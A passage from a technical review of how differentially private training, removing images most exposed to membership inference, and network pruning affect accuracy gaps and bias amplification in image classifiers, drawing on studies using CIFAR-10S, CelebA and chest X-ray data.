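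The lower accuracy does not explain the extra skew, because the ordinary baseline on CIFAR-10S was about as accurate as the final private model but had almost no skew. A likely explanation is that the private model learned the common link between colour and class but not the exceptions. The skew score also fell slightly as the researchers weakened the privacy guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 8.

Privacy noise may not explain the whole difference, because the private and ordinary models also used different batch sizes and step sizes. Private training did not increase skew in every setting, since the two CIFAR-100S baselines had nearly equal scores.

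### Tuning and pretraining

De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) suggested that much of the harm came from reusing settings tuned for ordinary training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets, including two image datasets. With settings tuned for ordinary training, private training lowered accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap on four, including both image datasets. Tuning the settings for private training improved accuracy on all six, but did not significantly narrow the accuracy gap on either image dataset.

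On CelebA, where the task was to recognise sex, tuning narrowed the gap in AUC between people with and without glasses, but not the gap in accuracy.

Demelius and colleagues also tested a variant that shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of clipping only the long ones, so images the network gets wrong keep their larger influence on training. On CelebA, the variant improved accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gap, with or without tuning, which supports the idea that clipping causes part of the harm. In most of the other comparisons, it did not significantly change the accuracy gap.

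A theory from Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, connects clipping, noise and group size. They derive an upper limit on a group's expected loss in a small network. The part due to privacy is proportional to

noise / (group's share of the data × strength of its features × clipping factor)

where the clipping factor is smaller for groups whose gradients lose more to clipping. If two groups differ only in size, this part is 19 times larger for a group with 5% of the data than for one with 95%. The theory assumes that the groups have entirely separate features, as in the ridge regression example, so it probably exaggerates the difference between groups of people who look much alike.

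Pretraining can supply features that all groups share. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took a network pretrained on 14 million everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays. On one dataset, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 reached an AUC of 89.2%, compared with 90.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On another, the figures were 79.5% and 81.1%. On average, the differences in AUC between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger with private training. They varied more in small groups, so the average does not rule out harm to a particular group.

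*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* also used pretraining, on 193,311 chest X-rays. It found a mild effect on fairness but no significant added discrimination. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and listed only five that examined how privacy affects fairness. They report that several studies found wider gaps between groups.

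Pretraining helps less when the fine-tuning images differ from the pretraining images. Xu and Chen pretrained a network on upright CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. They did not compare groups in this test, but a group whose images differ from the pretraining data could lose accuracy for the same reason.

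### Removing the most exposed images

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out from a network's output whether an image was in its training data. In one common version, the attacker trains a similar network on known images, then trains a second model to tell that network's outputs on those images from its outputs on others. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) warns that average figures can hide large differences between groups.

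In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that deleting the most exposed images from a training set exposes others that had seemed safe, which they called the onion effect. Hassanpour and colleagues extended the test to skewed data and private training. They used an attack to score every training image, removed the 5,000 that it most confidently identified as training images, and trained a new network on the rest. They did this three times, which reduced the training set from 50,000 images to 35,000.

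Accuracy fell, while the attack's success stayed the same or declined slightly. The skew score tended to rise on both colour-skewed datasets, though Hassanpour and colleagues show this only in graphs. They say that removal "may" increase bias, probably because under-represented groups lose accuracy.

The experiment did not include a comparison that removed the same number of images at random. Training on 30% fewer images would normally reduce accuracy whichever images were missing, so the results do not show how much the exposed images mattered.

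The choice of images deleted could also explain the rise in skew. In CIFAR-10S, only 2,500 training images have the rarer colouring for their class. If half of them were among the first 5,000 deleted, the share of images with the usual colouring would rise from 95% to about 97%, making colour a stronger cue. The researchers don't report how many images with the rarer colouring they deleted.

A high attack score does not prove that the network memorised an image in Feldman's sense, because the network might have classified an easy image confidently even if it had never been trained on it. Testing for memorisation in that sense requires comparing training with and without the image.

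### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller and faster. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the parameters closest to zero, usually in stages so that the network can adjust. Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks did poorly on unusual images, which often showed people from marginalised groups (cited in Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*).

Iofinova and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once and pruned them during training. They measured amplification with the formula Wang and colleagues used on CelebA. The table gives averages over the attributes and five training runs. Its last column shows how often the networks predicted each attribute's rarer answer, relative to how often that answer was correct.

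| Parameters removed | Accuracy | Amplification by sex | Amplification by age | Rarer answer, predicted / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 0.017 | 0.006 | 90% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 89% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 0.024 | 0.009 | 88% |
| 98% | 91.5% | 0.029 | 0.008 | 85% |
| 99% | 91.5% | 0.034 | 0.010 | 83% |
| 99.5% | 91.1% | 0.040 | 0.015 | 81% |

Amplification changed little at first, then grew faster. An engineer who chose the amount of pruning by average accuracy would remove 98% or 99% of the parameters and get a more accurate classifier with almost twice the amplification by sex.

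Part of the increase in bias amplification comes from the thresholds that turn scores into predictions. Pruned networks gave more uncertain scores and predicted rarer answers less often. When Iofinova and colleagues reset each attribute's threshold to correct the number of predictions, amplification fell at every level of pruning and almost disappeared in networks with up to 90% of their parameters removed.

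The unpruned network's predictions were often already uncertain for the images that pruning affected most. In the most heavily pruned networks, replacing the 5% most uncertain predictions with correct labels reduced average bias amplification by 23%.

Pruning hardly changed amplification by sex in networks that predicted only one attribute. Before pruning, it was already 0.15 for "oval face" and 0.11 for "big nose", compared with 0.04 and 0.03 in the networks that predicted all 40 attributes. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that learning many attributes helps a network develop varied features, and that heavy pruning removes this advantage. In the networks trained on all 40, pruning also made the predictions for different attributes more closely related.

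Some of the bias came from cropping. The usual version of CelebA often cuts off the part of the photograph where a necktie would be, so a network has to predict neckties from the face. With uncropped photographs, the amplification score for neckties at the highest level of pruning fell from 0.087 to 0.031.

### Less biased networks inside ordinary ones

Pruning can also reduce bias if it removes the right parts of a network. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) attach a switch to each filter or unit of an ordinary trained network and train only the switches. The training objective gives more weight to images that contradict a spurious cue and penalises features from which a second classifier can recover that cue.

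They tested this on digits whose background colour matched the label in 99.7% of training images. On test images without this link, the ordinary network was 66.1% accurate and the smaller network inside it 90.8%. For CelebA hair colour, the method had no labels for sex, so it inferred the misleading cue from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 76.5% to 87.5% after pruning about two thirds of the parameters.

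When the researchers instead ranked filters by the size of their parameters, pruning never improved on the original network. In a test with a weaker colour link, the learned switches raised accuracy from 88.9% to 91.9% with an ordinary loss and to 96.0% with extra weight on the exceptions. The effect of limiting the network depends on the training objective, as it does with strong weight decay under group DRO.

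The method works only if the original network contains a good smaller one. On CIFAR-10 images where the type of corruption matched the class 99.5% of the time, the ordinary network was 22.0% accurate and the pruned network was 21.9% accurate.

### How much lost memorisation explains

One possible explanation for these losses, based on Feldman's argument, is that small groups often depend on rare examples that a network has to memorise. The evidence for this is indirect because none of these studies measured memorisation by training with and without each image.

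Private training fits the explanation best. Suppose a network has a 10% chance of learning an image's correct label without training on it. At ε = 1, the privacy guarantee allows training on the image to raise this chance to only about 27%. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows a rise to 100%, but in practice clipping and noise can limit memorising much more than the guarantee requires. Xu and Chen also found that the digits a private network misclassified were mostly badly written, and a network might need to memorise unusual examples like these.

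The results for the digit "8" suggest a different problem. A network can learn what an eight looks like from 500 examples without memorising each one, but after 60 passes through the data its gradients on the eights were still large. Clipping and noise had kept it from learning the class properly. This is more like the delay that Bachoc and colleagues describe than the loss of a few memorised details.

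Memorisation explains the effect of pruning less well. With 99.5% of its parameters removed, a ResNet-18 has about 58,000 left for CelebA's 162,770 training images, so it probably has little room to memorise. But if this lack of room alone caused the extra bias, pruning should also have increased amplification in the networks that predicted one attribute, and it did not. Removing parts of a network can also help a minority, as it did in De Moura Matos and colleagues' tests and when FairDropout switched off the units that memorised examples.

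The skew that Hassanpour and colleagues' six techniques added in ordinary training probably did not come from memorising fewer pictures either. On the original CIFAR-10, the techniques raised the membership attack's AUC from 0.55 to 0.65, even as the gap between training and validation accuracy shrank from 1.4 points to 0.3. On CIFAR-10S, where the skew rose, the attack's AUC was 0.85 both before and after they were applied.
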